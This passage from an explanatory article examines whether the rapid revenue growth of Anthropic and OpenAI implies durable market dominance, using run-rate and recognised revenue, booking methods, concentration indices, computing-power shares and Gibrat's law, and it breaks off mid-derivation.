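# What Firm Growth Statistics Imply about Concentration among Frontier AI Developers

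## What is the question, and how are revenue and concentration measured?

Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies that train large AI models, Claude and GPT, and sell access to them. Very few tech companies with more than $1 billion in revenue have ever grown by over 100% a year, and these two have far exceeded that pace. In *An update on AI's most important number*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, You and Bye (2026) judge that both are growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, or faster. Some observers conclude from this growth that one or two companies will dominate AI permanently. Economists have gathered statistics on how firms grow, and on how long the biggest stay on top, since at least the 1930s, and these statistics can help test that conclusion.

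David Sacks, a technology investor whom Fortune (2026) describes as President Trump's former AI czar, argued in 2026 that Anthropic is on course to become the most powerful monopoly in history. All-In, the podcast he co-hosts, discussed the question in May in a chapter of *Elon's Anthropic Deal, The Next AI Monopoly?, "FDA for AI" Panic* (2026). The chapter heading lists "major overreaction" as one possible answer.

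Sacks reasoned from three premises: that technology markets consolidate, with most sales ending up with a few firms and sometimes one; that only Anthropic and OpenAI have substantial revenue from AI; and that growth of about tenfold a year will continue.

These premises do not yet imply a monopoly, because the premise about revenue is about two firms. For Anthropic to pull far ahead of OpenAI, it must grow faster than OpenAI for long enough to open a large gap, and even a very high growth rate won't do this if OpenAI grows just as fast.

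The assumption of tenfold annual growth can also hold for only a few years. You and Bye calculate, "very naively" in their own words, that if frontier AI revenue tripled every year, it would match the present world economy in about six years. Tenfold growth is roughly two years of tripling in one, so it would take about three. Either growth slows well before then or AI remakes the whole economy, and an argument for lasting dominance has to hold after the slowdown as well as before it.

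People who argue this way often run three claims together:

1. The AI industry will become very large.
2. Two firms will hold most of it.
3. The same one or two firms will go on holding most of it for many years (durable dominance).

Fast growth is good evidence that the industry will become large, but much weaker evidence about how it will be divided among firms. A made-up market of four firms illustrates this. Revenues are in billions of dollars, with market shares in brackets.

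| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Firm D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50 (50%) | 30 (30%) | 10 (10%) | 10 (10%) | 100 |
| Year 2 | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) | 1,000 |

A and B have both grown tenfold, but neither has gained market share because C and D also grew tenfold. If C and D had not grown, A and B's combined share would have risen from 80% to almost 98%, but A's revenue would still be the same multiple of B's.

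### Who is a frontier developer

A *frontier AI developer* is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. The definition is relative, so a company can drop out of the group because others improve, even if its own models get no worse.

Lawmakers may want a fixed threshold instead. A draft safety bill that Anthropic wrote and circulated in the US Congress in October 2026 counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Sacks objected that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The objection has force on this point, because each time computing gets cheaper, more companies can cross a fixed threshold, and the number of "frontier" developers rises even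 if the companies at the top stay the same.

### Run-rate and recognised revenue

Most headlines about these companies use *run-rate revenue*, the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a full year. *Recognised revenue* is what a company reports for a completed period under accounting rules (in the United States, generally accepted accounting principles, or GAAP).

Suppose a company takes in $8 million in July, $10 million in August and $12 million in September. Its recognised revenue for the quarter is $30 million, or $120 million a year at that pace. Its run rate at the end of September is $144 million, twelve times that month's revenue. The run rate is a projection, not money the company has received, and it is higher because it uses only September, the month with the most revenue.

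Anthropic gave its formula for revenue run rate in the papers for its stock market listing. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, explains that the company multiplies the usage fees customers paid over the last 28 days by 13, which covers 364 days, and adds one month's subscription fees multiplied by 12. Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews had reported the same formula in May from an unnamed source, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced. For example, $5 million of usage fees over 28 days and $2 million of monthly subscription fees would give a run rate of $5 million × 13 + $2 million × 12 = $89 million.

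The multiplier magnifies unusual spending. A customer who runs one atypical $10 million job inside the 28 days adds $130 million to the run rate, even if the job never recurs. Anthropic warns investors that the figure can swing with holiday usage and can include fees from customers it later finds in breach of its usage policies. It also says that the figure is neither GAAP revenue nor a forecast, and that no outsider has verified it.

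For a fast-growing firm, run-rate revenue can far exceed recognised revenue. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion as of October 31, 2026, while its recognised revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). Ehsan multiplied the latest quarter's recognised revenue by four and got about $67.8 billion, still well below the run rate. Recognised revenue is the more reliable measure, though it comes from unaudited interim accounts (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026).

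Revenue comparisons depend on dates as well as definitions. You and Bye estimate that the two developers' combined run rate recently took around four months to double, and they warn that the dates behind such figures are uncertain. At that rate, a firm grows by about 41% in two months, so two firms of equal size would appear to differ by about 41% if one published its run rate for August and the other for October.

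### Gross and net booking

Developers sell some of their AI services through cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out computing power and also resell AI models. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, which keeps $20 and leaves the developer with $80. The developer records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense under *gross booking*, but only $80 of revenue under *net booking*.

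According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), Anthropic records the full (gross) amount of certain partner sales, while OpenAI records only its own share. The accounting professor Francine McKenna told Axios that the choice depends on whether the company is the principal or the agent in the sale, which is determined by who controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivery. Anthropic considers itself the principal. McKenna added that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the regulator. Both methods comply with GAAP.

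A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that booking revenue net instead of gross would lower the company's figure by about 6% to 10%. The effect seems much bigger for OpenAI. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, found that the $70 billion run rate widely cited in September came from an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales for investors using Anthropic's method. Under OpenAI's own method, the run rate was $50 billion, or 29% less.

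The gap between gross and net revenue depends on the share of sales that go through partners and the cut those partners keep. If 40% of sales go through partners who keep 20%, net revenue is 8% below gross, which is in the range for Anthropic. For the gap to reach 29%, OpenAI's partners would have to handle a far larger share of its sales or keep a far larger cut, unless the restated figure was too high.

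Even when both companies' revenue is measured by the same method, the comparison depends on which method is used. If these adjustments are right, Anthropic is 26% to 32% larger relative to OpenAI when both book net revenue than when both book gross. The choice of method affects growth rates less. Gross and net revenue grow at the same rate as long as partners' share of sales and their cut stay the same. If a developer shifts its sales towards cloud partners, its gross revenue grows faster than its net revenue, and some of the apparent growth is only a change of sales channel.

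### Growth, lead and concentration

*Log growth* is the natural logarithm of this period's revenue divided by last period's. A firm that goes from $100 million to $300 million has a log growth of ln 3, about 1.10. If it then quadruples, its log growth is ln 4, about 1.39. The sum is ln 12, about 2.48, and the firm is twelve times its original size. Percentage growth rates do not add up this way. A firm that doubles and then halves is back where it started, and its log growth rates, +0.69 and −0.69, sum to zero, but its percentage growth averages 25% a year.

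The *log ratio* is the natural logarithm of one firm's revenue divided by its rival's. Zero means that they are the same size. In the four-firm market, A's log ratio to B is ln(50/30), about 0.51, in both years. It changes by a simple rule:

new log ratio = old log ratio + A's log growth − B's log growth

If A's revenue doubles from 50 to 100 while B's triples from 30 to 90, the new log ratio of A's revenue to B's is 0.51 + 0.69 − 1.10, or about 0.10, and A is only slightly ahead. The log ratio changes only by the difference between the two firms' log growth, however fast both grow. Tenfold growth alone is therefore no argument for a monopoly, and it matters a great deal whether one firm can keep outgrowing another. One hypothesis about this, Gibrat's law, is that a firm's proportional growth does not depend on its size.

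In a market with only two firms, the leader's share is 73% at a log ratio of 1, 88% at 2, and 95% at 3.

The *two-firm share* is the part of a market's revenue that its two largest firms take, 80% in the example. It depends on how the market is defined. You and Bye put every other dedicated model developer's annual revenue run rate below $1 billion as of late 2025 or 2026, so the two leaders take nearly all the revenue among dedicated developers. This is the strongest support for Sacks's premise that only two firms have substantial AI revenue, but it omits Alphabet, which trains the Gemini models and sells them from inside a much larger business. Counting Alphabet requires guessing how much of its search and cloud income comes from AI.

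Defining the market more broadly leads to double counting. If a customer pays a coding app $100 and the app pays Anthropic $60 to use Claude, the two companies report $160 in revenue from $100 of final spending. The same happens with cloud revenue, since Anthropic pays Amazon and Alphabet for computing power with money from its own customers. The total for the generative AI industry that You and Bye cite, from the research newsletter Exponential View, excludes such duplicates.

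The *Herfindahl-Hirschman index*, or HHI, is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage shares. For the four firms it is 2,500 + 900 + 100 + 100 = 3,600. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a hundred equal firms score 100. US antitrust agencies classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated in their 2023 merger guidelines. Squaring gives a very large leader heavy weight. If A had 70% and the other three 10% each, the two-firm share would still be 80%, but the HHI would be 5,200.

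Both measures depend only on the sizes of the market shares, not on which firms hold them. If C and D overtake A and B, so that C has 50%, D has 30%, and A and B have 10% each, the two-firm share is still 80% and the HHI is still 3,600. A market can stay highly concentrated for decades while its leaders change, so checking for durable dominance requires following particular firms from year to year.

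### What revenue leaves out

Revenue is price times quantity, and neither measures capability. A developer can have the best model and sell little of it, or cut its prices and earn less even as more people use its models. Free use brings in no direct revenue. A free chatbot may have a huge audience, and a company that publishes its model for anyone to download gets no fee when others run it, so a developer can have very little revenue even if its model is widely used.

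Revenue also doesn't measure computing power, and two developers with equal revenue may have very different amounts of it on order. Developers rent computing power years ahead, so it is a better guide to the models they can train next than this quarter's sales are. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of them for computing and related infrastructure, total $900.9 billion, about half of which the company expects to incur by the end of 2030.

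Models also bring in no revenue before their release, although a developer can use them inside the company. Rijo quotes a warning to investors in which Anthropic writes that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The definition comes from Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and meeting it would trigger extra precautions. A model that speeds up research could considerably widen its developer's lead before customers paid for it.

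## How fast have the leading AI developers grown, and how much of the market do they hold?

In October 2023 Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $100 million and OpenAI's was about $1.3 billion. At the end of October 2026 Anthropic's was about $81 billion, while the latest reported figure for OpenAI was $50 billion. Neither company published full accounts before Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, so most revenue figures from the intervening years come from company announcements and press reports.

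### Run rates since 2023

Epoch AI gathered dated press reports for the years up to early 2025. The May 2025 figures come from Efrati's *‘AI Native’ Startups Pass $15 Billion in Annualized Revenue*, on the technology news site The Information. For 2026, Willison collected Anthropic's own announcements, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists several run rates in between, and Voronoi (2026), a data chart site, gives Epoch's numbers for both companies early in the year. Amounts are in billions of dollars, gross for Anthropic and net for OpenAI except where marked.

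| Date | Anthropic (gross) | OpenAI (net) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | – | 0.21 | Epoch AI |
| August 2023 | – | 1.0 | Epoch AI |
| October 2023 | 0.10 | 1.3 | Epoch AI |
| December 2023 | – | 1.6 | Epoch AI |
| June 2024 | – | 3.4 | Epoch AI |
| September 2024 | – | 4.0 | Epoch AI |
| January 2025 | 0.88 | – | Epoch AI |
| March 2025 | 1.4 | – | Epoch AI |
| May 2025 | 3 | 10 | Efrati |
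| August 2025 | – | 13 | You and Bye |
| End of 2025 | 9 | about 21 | You and Bye |
| February 2026 | 14 | – | Futurum Group |
| March 2026 | 19 | about 24 | Voronoi |
| Early April 2026 | over 30 | about 25 | Willison, You and Bye |
| May 2026 | over 47 | – | Willison |
| August 2026 | 65 | over 40 | You and Bye |
| 30 September 2026 | about 71 | – | Ehsan |
| Early October 2026 | – | 50 (about 70 gross) | Mills |
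| 31 October 2026 | about 81 | – | Ehsan |

OpenAI's figures for the end of 2025 and for April 2026 come from subtracting Anthropic's run rate from the combined totals that You and Bye give. The sources also conflict in places. Futurum Group puts Anthropic at $87 million in January 2024, below Epoch AI's figure of $100 million for the previous October. Epoch AI allows for an error of about 30% either way in each reported amount in its modelling, and it warns in *AI companies*, its database of such figures, that no single data point is completely reliable. Errors of this size hardly affect the finding of an eight-hundredfold increase, but they make it much harder to tell which company is ahead.

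Over the three years from October 2023, Anthropic's revenue grew about 8.8-fold a year on average and OpenAI's about 3.4-fold. The log ratio of Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's rose from −2.6 to about +0.5, or to about +0.15 if both companies' sales are counted gross.

### Anthropic's recognised revenue

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares on a stock exchange, made its accounts public. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, lists revenue of $4.585 billion for 2025 and $2.545 billion for the first nine months of that year, which leaves $2.040 billion for the fourth quarter. An amended filing in November 2026 added accounts for the third quarter of 2026.

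| Quarter | Recognised revenue ($ billion) | Growth on previous quarter | Log growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 1.382 | – | – |
| Q4 2025 | 2.040 | 48% | 0.39 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.731 | 132% | 0.84 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.555 | 144% | 0.89 |
| Q3 2026 | 16.956 | 47% | 0.38 |

Anthropic's log revenue growth more than halved between the second and third quarters of 2026. The increase in dollars also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion, so the larger base doesn't fully explain the slowdown. But the third-quarter growth rate was almost the same as in the last quarter of 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was an eighth as large. If revenue kept growing 47% a quarter, it would still increase 4.6-fold in a year. The first half of 2026 was exceptional, with growth at a pace that would multiply revenue about thirtyfold in a year.

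Price cuts explain little of the slowdown. Anthropic told investors that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Adding that sum back raises third-quarter log growth from 0.38 to 0.42, still less than half of the previous quarter's 0.89. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points instead to several Anthropic releases in a row that many users disliked, while a rival OpenAI model impressed them. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer, and he expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

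Growth also became more expensive. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which it attributes mainly to computing power bought at short notice. The loss also includes about $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Sacra puts third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure at $9.9 billion. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's contracts commit it to a further $70.7 billion in the twelve months after 30 September. That is about equal to its annualized revenue on that date, so it needs more growth to pay for anything else.

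How easily Anthropic's revenue could fall depends partly on who pays it and how. Usage fees made up 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions 21%, according to Sacra. Customers who pay by use can cut back without cancelling anything. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue. Customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then, so the firm has grown largely by selling more to the same buyers. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion over the nine months, came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms.

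### What a strong month does to the run rate

The slowdown appears earlier in Anthropic's run rate than in its quarterly revenue, because quarterly revenue averages over three months. The run rate grew by about 47% a month from the end of 2025 to early April 2026, about 22% a month from then to the end of July, and less than 8% a month from the end of July to the end of October.

Within those last three months, the run rate rose by about $6 billion in August and September together, then by about $10 billion in October alone. If all of October's rise came from usage fees, which the formula multiplies by 13, customers spent only about $770 million more in that 28-day window than in the one before it. Many customers trying a new model at once could cause a temporary increase of this size, and so could the calendar. Every 28-day window has four of each weekday, but the one that ended on 30 September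 included the US Labor Day holiday.

Anthropic's run rate grew at a pace of about 2.4-fold a year over the three months to October. Treating October's 14% rise as the new trend would put growth at nearly fivefold a year, about twice that pace. Ehsan notes that Anthropic warned investors that growth in the run rate will slow, perhaps sharply.

A run rate can also understate the coming year's revenue if the company keeps growing, as Anthropic's usually has. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, and the company took in $33.2 billion over the next nine months. Its run rate was $30 billion in early April, and it took in $28.5 billion in the second and third quarters alone, almost as much as that run rate projected for a full year.

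The fourth quarter of 2026 will be a fair test of whether the October figure is too high or too low. If the run rate stays at $81 billion, revenue for the quarter will be about $20 billion, 19% more than in the third. To match the third quarter's 47% growth, Anthropic would need about $24.9 billion, which means an average run rate of nearly $110 billion in November and December.

### The two developers combined

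Some of Anthropic's growth came from catching up with a larger rival. To remove this effect, You and Bye add the two companies' run rates. The total was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. It grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In about the first seven and a half months of 2026 it grew 3.5-fold, an annual rate of 7.5-fold.

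Acceleration at this scale is very unusual, since growth normally slows as a company gets larger. You and Bye offer two possible explanations. The first is a temporary spurt that came when coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, became good enough around the end of 2025 for businesses to spend heavily on them. OpenAI had a similar spurt after it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, when its revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024. The second is that each new level of ability brings in a new wave of customers, so growth does not settle down as it has in other technology industries.

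The evidence since August fits the first reading better. Anthropic's $71 billion at the end of September and OpenAI's $50 billion in early October add up to $121 billion, 15% more than the August total. That is 2.3-fold growth a year if the two totals are two months apart, or 3.1-fold if they are one and a half months apart, no faster than in 2024. The four-month doubling time estimated by You and Bye was already a slowdown, since the total had nearly doubled in the first quarter. Two months of imprecisely dated reports can't settle which reading is right, especially as Anthropic's October rise came afterwards.

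The series also adds one company's gross figure to the other's net figure. If both companies used Anthropic's method, the total at the end of September would be about $141 billion, though its growth would be much the same.

### When Anthropic overtook OpenAI

In February 2026 Epoch AI forecast that Anthropic's revenue run rate would overtake OpenAI's in August 2026, at about $43 billion, with a 90% interval from February 2026 to April 2027. The forecast extended an exponential trend, which assumes a constant proportional growth rate, fitted to each company's run rates from the date it first reported $1 billion. The fitted growth rates were 3.4-fold a year for OpenAI and tenfold for Anthropic. Epoch also found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to about sevenfold a year since July 2025, which would have delayed the crossing to December 2026.

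In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that the "most likely world" was perhaps one in which Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's within a year.

Anthropic's run rate overtook OpenAI's in about four months. By early April it was over $30 billion, compared with about $25 billion for OpenAI. The crossover fell within Epoch's interval but well before its central date, and the slower variant of the forecast got the direction wrong. In August OpenAI was almost exactly on its trend line, at a little over $40 billion, while Anthropic was at $65 billion, 50% above the forecast. Both trend lines had fitted past data almost perfectly, with R² values (the share of variation that a fit accounts for) of 0.99 and 0.98, but one of them failed within weeks. Epoch had warned that its intervals reflected only the noise in past data.

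The companies' own plans were no more accurate. Press reports of investor material suggested that OpenAI was budgeting for 2.2-fold growth in 2026 and Anthropic for fourfold or less, but Anthropic's run rate had grown ninefold by the end of October.

Whether Anthropic was still clearly ahead in the autumn depends on how revenue is booked. In September, OpenAI's gross revenue was 1.4 times its net revenue ($70 billion against $50 billion). If that ratio held all year, Anthropic passed OpenAI on the gross method only around May. Its lead on that method was about 16% in August and had almost vanished by the end of September, at $71 billion against $70 billion. With both companies' revenue booked net, Anthropic was still about 30% ahead. On either method the gap narrowed after August, because Anthropic's growth slowed while OpenAI's stayed close to its earlier rate.

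### The two-firm share on different denominators

Whether only two firms have substantial AI revenue depends on which firms are compared. The narrowest count in wide use is The Information's, which covers start-ups that sell AI models or applications. The headline of its original article puts Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share at 89%. MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* reports that the count covers 34 start-ups with nearly $80 billion in annualised revenue, about half of it Anthropic's. Judging by Anthropic's run rate, the count dates from the spring of 2026.

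A year earlier, in 2025, the same database put total revenue at $15 billion, including $10 billion for OpenAI and $3 billion for Anthropic, according to Efrati. The two firms' combined share was 87%, and it barely changed over the next year while total revenue grew more than fivefold and the leader changed. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index fell from about 4,900 to about 4,100 because OpenAI's two-thirds share gave way to a more even split between the two firms.

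This count covers only start-ups, so it excludes Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and the large Chinese internet companies. It includes application companies such as Cursor, which sells a coding tool and pays model developers for much of what it sells.

Comparing the leaders with Chinese developers gives a similar result. *Examining China's AI Financing*, a study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, found that Chinese companies' revenues are far below those of their American peers. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) reproduces Rhodium's estimates by company: $65 billion for Anthropic, $40 billion for OpenAI, $4 billion for ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Z.ai, $1 billion for Moonshot, $0.8 billion for MiniMax and $0.5 billion for DeepSeek. Anthropic and OpenAI account for 91% of these eight firms'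 combined revenue, and the HHI for the group is about 4,390.

A much broader denominator is all spending on generative AI, including applications and the AI services of large technology companies. You and Bye, citing Exponential View, put this market at nearly $200 billion a year in August 2026. The two leaders' $105 billion is about 53% of that, or about 60% with OpenAI's sales counted gross. The HHI depends on how the other 47% is divided among firms, and there are no reliable data on that. If many small firms hold it, the index is about 1,460. If no other firm is larger than OpenAI, the index is at most about 2,300, but it could be higher if Microsoft or Alphabet is larger. The American threshold for a highly concentrated market, 1,800, lies inside this range.

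| Basis | Two-firm share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| AI start-ups, May 2025 (Efrati) | 87% | 4,840–5,020 |
| AI start-ups, spring 2026 (MediaPost) | 89% | 4,020–4,140 |
| Two leaders and six Chinese developers, summer 2026 (China Money Network) | 91% | about 4,390 |
| All generative AI, August 2026 (You and Bye) | about 53% | 1,460–2,300, or higher |
| World AI computing power in use, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 15–20% | unknown |

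### Developers with small or unreported AI revenue

The largest gap in these counts is Alphabet's revenue from its Gemini models, which it does not report. Sacra notes that the Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August 2026, when ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, reported £1.5 billion of revenue for 2023, but other parts of the group paid it that money for research.

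Epoch AI tried to estimate Gemini's 2024 sales from web traffic, app downloads and visits to developer documentation, assuming that each visit was worth about as much as a visit to OpenAI's or Anthropic's services. It allowed for the true value to be up to five times higher or lower, and its result still differed from other public estimates by 48% to 85%.

By a rough calculation, adding $16 billion for Alphabet's outside sales from Gemini to the total for the eight firms above would lower the two-firm share from 91% to 80%. If those sales were $40 billion, Alphabet would equal OpenAI, the two-firm share would be about 68%, and it would no longer make sense to speak of two leading firms.

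In January 2025, Microsoft was reportedly earning AI revenue at a rate of $13 billion a year, twice the combined rate of OpenAI and Anthropic. Much of this came from selling OpenAI's and other companies' models through its Copilot assistant and Azure cloud. Epoch leaves Microsoft out of its comparison of developers because the company did not train most of the models it sold. That is the right choice for measuring who builds frontier models, but a study of who controls access to customers should include Microsoft.

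Meta gave its Llama models away for download and charged nothing for its chatbot, so their value to Meta came mostly through its advertising business. In early 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX, was planning for about $100 million of annual revenue. Mistral, the French developer, had a run rate of about $40 million in late 2024. These figures are old, but both companies fall under You and Bye's $1 billion ceiling for smaller developers.

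Rhodium now puts Z.ai and Moonshot at $1 billion or more in annual revenue, so the same ceiling no longer holds for the Chinese developers. Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, went from $74 million in January 2026 to $1.6 billion in August, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Rhodium study. Its revenue grew roughly twentyfold in those seven months, while Anthropic's grew sevenfold. Growth from such a small base is a poor guide to future growth, but it is evidence against the idea that the leaders are growing fastest because they lead. Investors also seem to expect the smaller firms to gain ground, since Rhodium finds that they valued Moonshot at about 50 times its annual revenue and DeepSeek at 163 times, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 21 times for Anthropic.

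Estimates for individual Chinese firms vary. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) says the figures for ByteDance and Alibaba include cloud computing and related business. 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, a Chinese summary of Epoch's October 2026 report on these companies, says the figures mainly cover sales of access to models. Epoch estimates DeepSeek's revenue at about $1 billion, twice Rhodium's estimate. None of these differences changes the two-firm share by more than about one percentage point.

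Revenue understates the use of Chinese models by much more than that, because most of these developers publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters that anyone with enough computing power can download and run. On 26 August 2026 Z.ai put a new model, GLM 5.3 Flash, on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers choose among companies that run AI models. 张 reports that twelve other companies were offering the model within a day and 26 by mid-September, eight of them at lower prices than Z.ai. Z.ai's share of the model's traffic fell from 88% to 22% in twenty days, while total use rose by 17%.

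Epoch estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. If nearly all of DeepSeek's revenue comes from this spending, customers pay roughly $6 billion to $12 billion a year to use its models, more than ByteDance earns from AI. Other firms that run the models collect most of that money, and none of the counts of developers include them. Developers' revenue therefore overstates how much of the world's AI use depends on two American companies.

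### Shares of the world's computing power

Computing power is much less concentrated than revenue. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) measures it in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. About 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025. Assuming three months between sale and first use, about 16 million were running. OpenAI used about 1.7 million of them, Anthropic probably a little over 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the computing power running worldwide.

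The computing power used by Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory is harder to estimate, because their parent companies also use chips for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and Meta about a tenth. If each laboratory used around half of its parent's chips, the five best-supplied developers together still had less than half the world total. Epoch calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data. A longer delay between a chip's sale and its use would raise the developers' share.

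Much of the remainder belongs to companies that could supply a new competitor or become one. Some already supply their rivals. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. xAI stands to earn far more from renting chips to a rival than it has reported earning from its own models. Google competes directly with Anthropic but is also one of its investors and largest suppliers.

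The two leaders' share of computing power is rising, though. OpenAI's data centres used 0.2 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster than that, about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more with each watt. The world's stock of computing power tripled in 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two firms that together hold 20% of the world's supply quadruple their computing power every year while the total triples. Their share reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in Anthropic's spending on compute at fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold.

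This growth in share has a limit, because once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip makers and data-centre builders can add to the total. Epoch expects investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. For the developers' computing power to keep quadrupling from that point, this investment would have to more than double every year, which Epoch thinks is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the growth of the whole economy.

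## What would Gibrat's law imply for the shares of two leading firms?

Under Gibrat's law, a firm's size has no effect on its chance of growing by any given percentage. A firm with $10 billion of revenue is as likely to double next year as a firm with $100 million. The French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed the law, which he called the law of proportionate effect, in *Les inégalités économiques* (1931) to explain why a few firms are so much larger than the rest. Steindl, in the encyclopedia article *Size Distributions in Economics*, credits J. C. Kapteyn and Francis Galton with the same idea. Sutton (1997), in *Gibrat's Legacy*, surveys the research that followed and how studies of new firms entering markets changed it.

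Gibrat's law is a useful benchmark for Anthropic and OpenAI because it assumes neither firm has an advantage, so any concentration it produces comes from luck. The law also has some empirical support. *Systematic Differences* (2017) reports that the evidence on firm growth does not support the idea that low-cost firms keep outgrowing high-cost ones, and *The Growth of Firms in Theory and in Practice*, a survey, concludes that corporate growth rates are random. The law is still only an approximation, and real firms depart from it in several ways.

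### How equal chances produce unequal firms

Gibrat made three assumptions, which Fujiwara, Di Guilmi and colleagues set out in *Do Pareto-Zipf and Gibrat laws hold true?*: growth does not depend on size, one period's growth is unrelated to the last period's, and firms do not affect one another. If X(t) is a firm's size in year t and ε(t) is its proportional growth in that year, then

X(t) = X(0) × (1 + ε(1)) × (1 + ε(2)) × … × (1 + ε(t))

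Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln X(t) = ln X(0) + ln(1 + ε(1)) + ln(1 + ε(2)) + … + ln(1 + ε(t))

According to the central limit theorem, the sum of many small, independent random amounts follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, whatever the distribution of the separate amounts. The logarithms of firm sizes are such sums, so they approach a bell curve, and the sizes themselves become *lognormal*, with many small firms and a few very large ones. Michał Kalecki restated the argument rigorously in *On the Gibrat Distribution* (1945) and pointed out that any initial distribution of sizes drifts towards this shape.

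If the yearly shocks have mean m and variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation), then after t years log size has mean mt and variance σ²t. The variance grows in proportion to time, without limit.

*A new approach to business fluctuations* (Delli Gatti, Di Guilmi and colleagues, 2003) separates a weak form of Gibrat's law, in which growth is independent of size, from a strong form, in which sizes also become lognormal. The weak form can hold even when the largest firms are bigger than a lognormal distribution would predict, as they often are.

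An example with sixteen firms shows how the spread leads to concentration. Each firm starts with $100 million of revenue, which is equally likely to double or halve each year. Suppose the outcomes match those odds exactly for four years.

| Good years out of four | Number of firms | Revenue of each ($ million) | Market share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1,600 | 41% |
| 3 | 4 | 400 | 10% |
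| 2 | 6 | 100 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 4 | 25 | 0.6% |
| 0 | 1 | 6.25 | 0.2% |

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises from 625 to about 2,140, past the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. The leading firm has no better product or management than the others, though an observer who arrived in the fourth year could easily think it did. Its chance of doubling next year is still one in two.

Concentration can thus rise by chance alone, an idea that the economists Hart and Prais brought to the study of business concentration in 1956. Kantarelis (1993), in *The Evolution of Industrial Concentration Due to Luck*, found in computer simulations that sizes become even more skewed when firms can shrink as well as grow. In a recent model of economic development, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Economic growth and the rise of large firms* (2026), Gibrat's law holds at every date while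 large firms become steadily more important.

A good fit does not prove that luck is the cause, because other processes can produce similar curves. The encyclopedia article *Industrial Concentration* lists Hart and Prais among several studies that generate realistic size distributions from random processes, but says that no widely accepted theory of industrial structure came out of these studies.

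### Two firms with random growth

Call the two firms A and B. Each year, A's log growth is g + a, where g is the growth that both firms share and a is A's own shock. B's log growth is g + b. Only the difference, a − b, changes the log ratio, so after T years:

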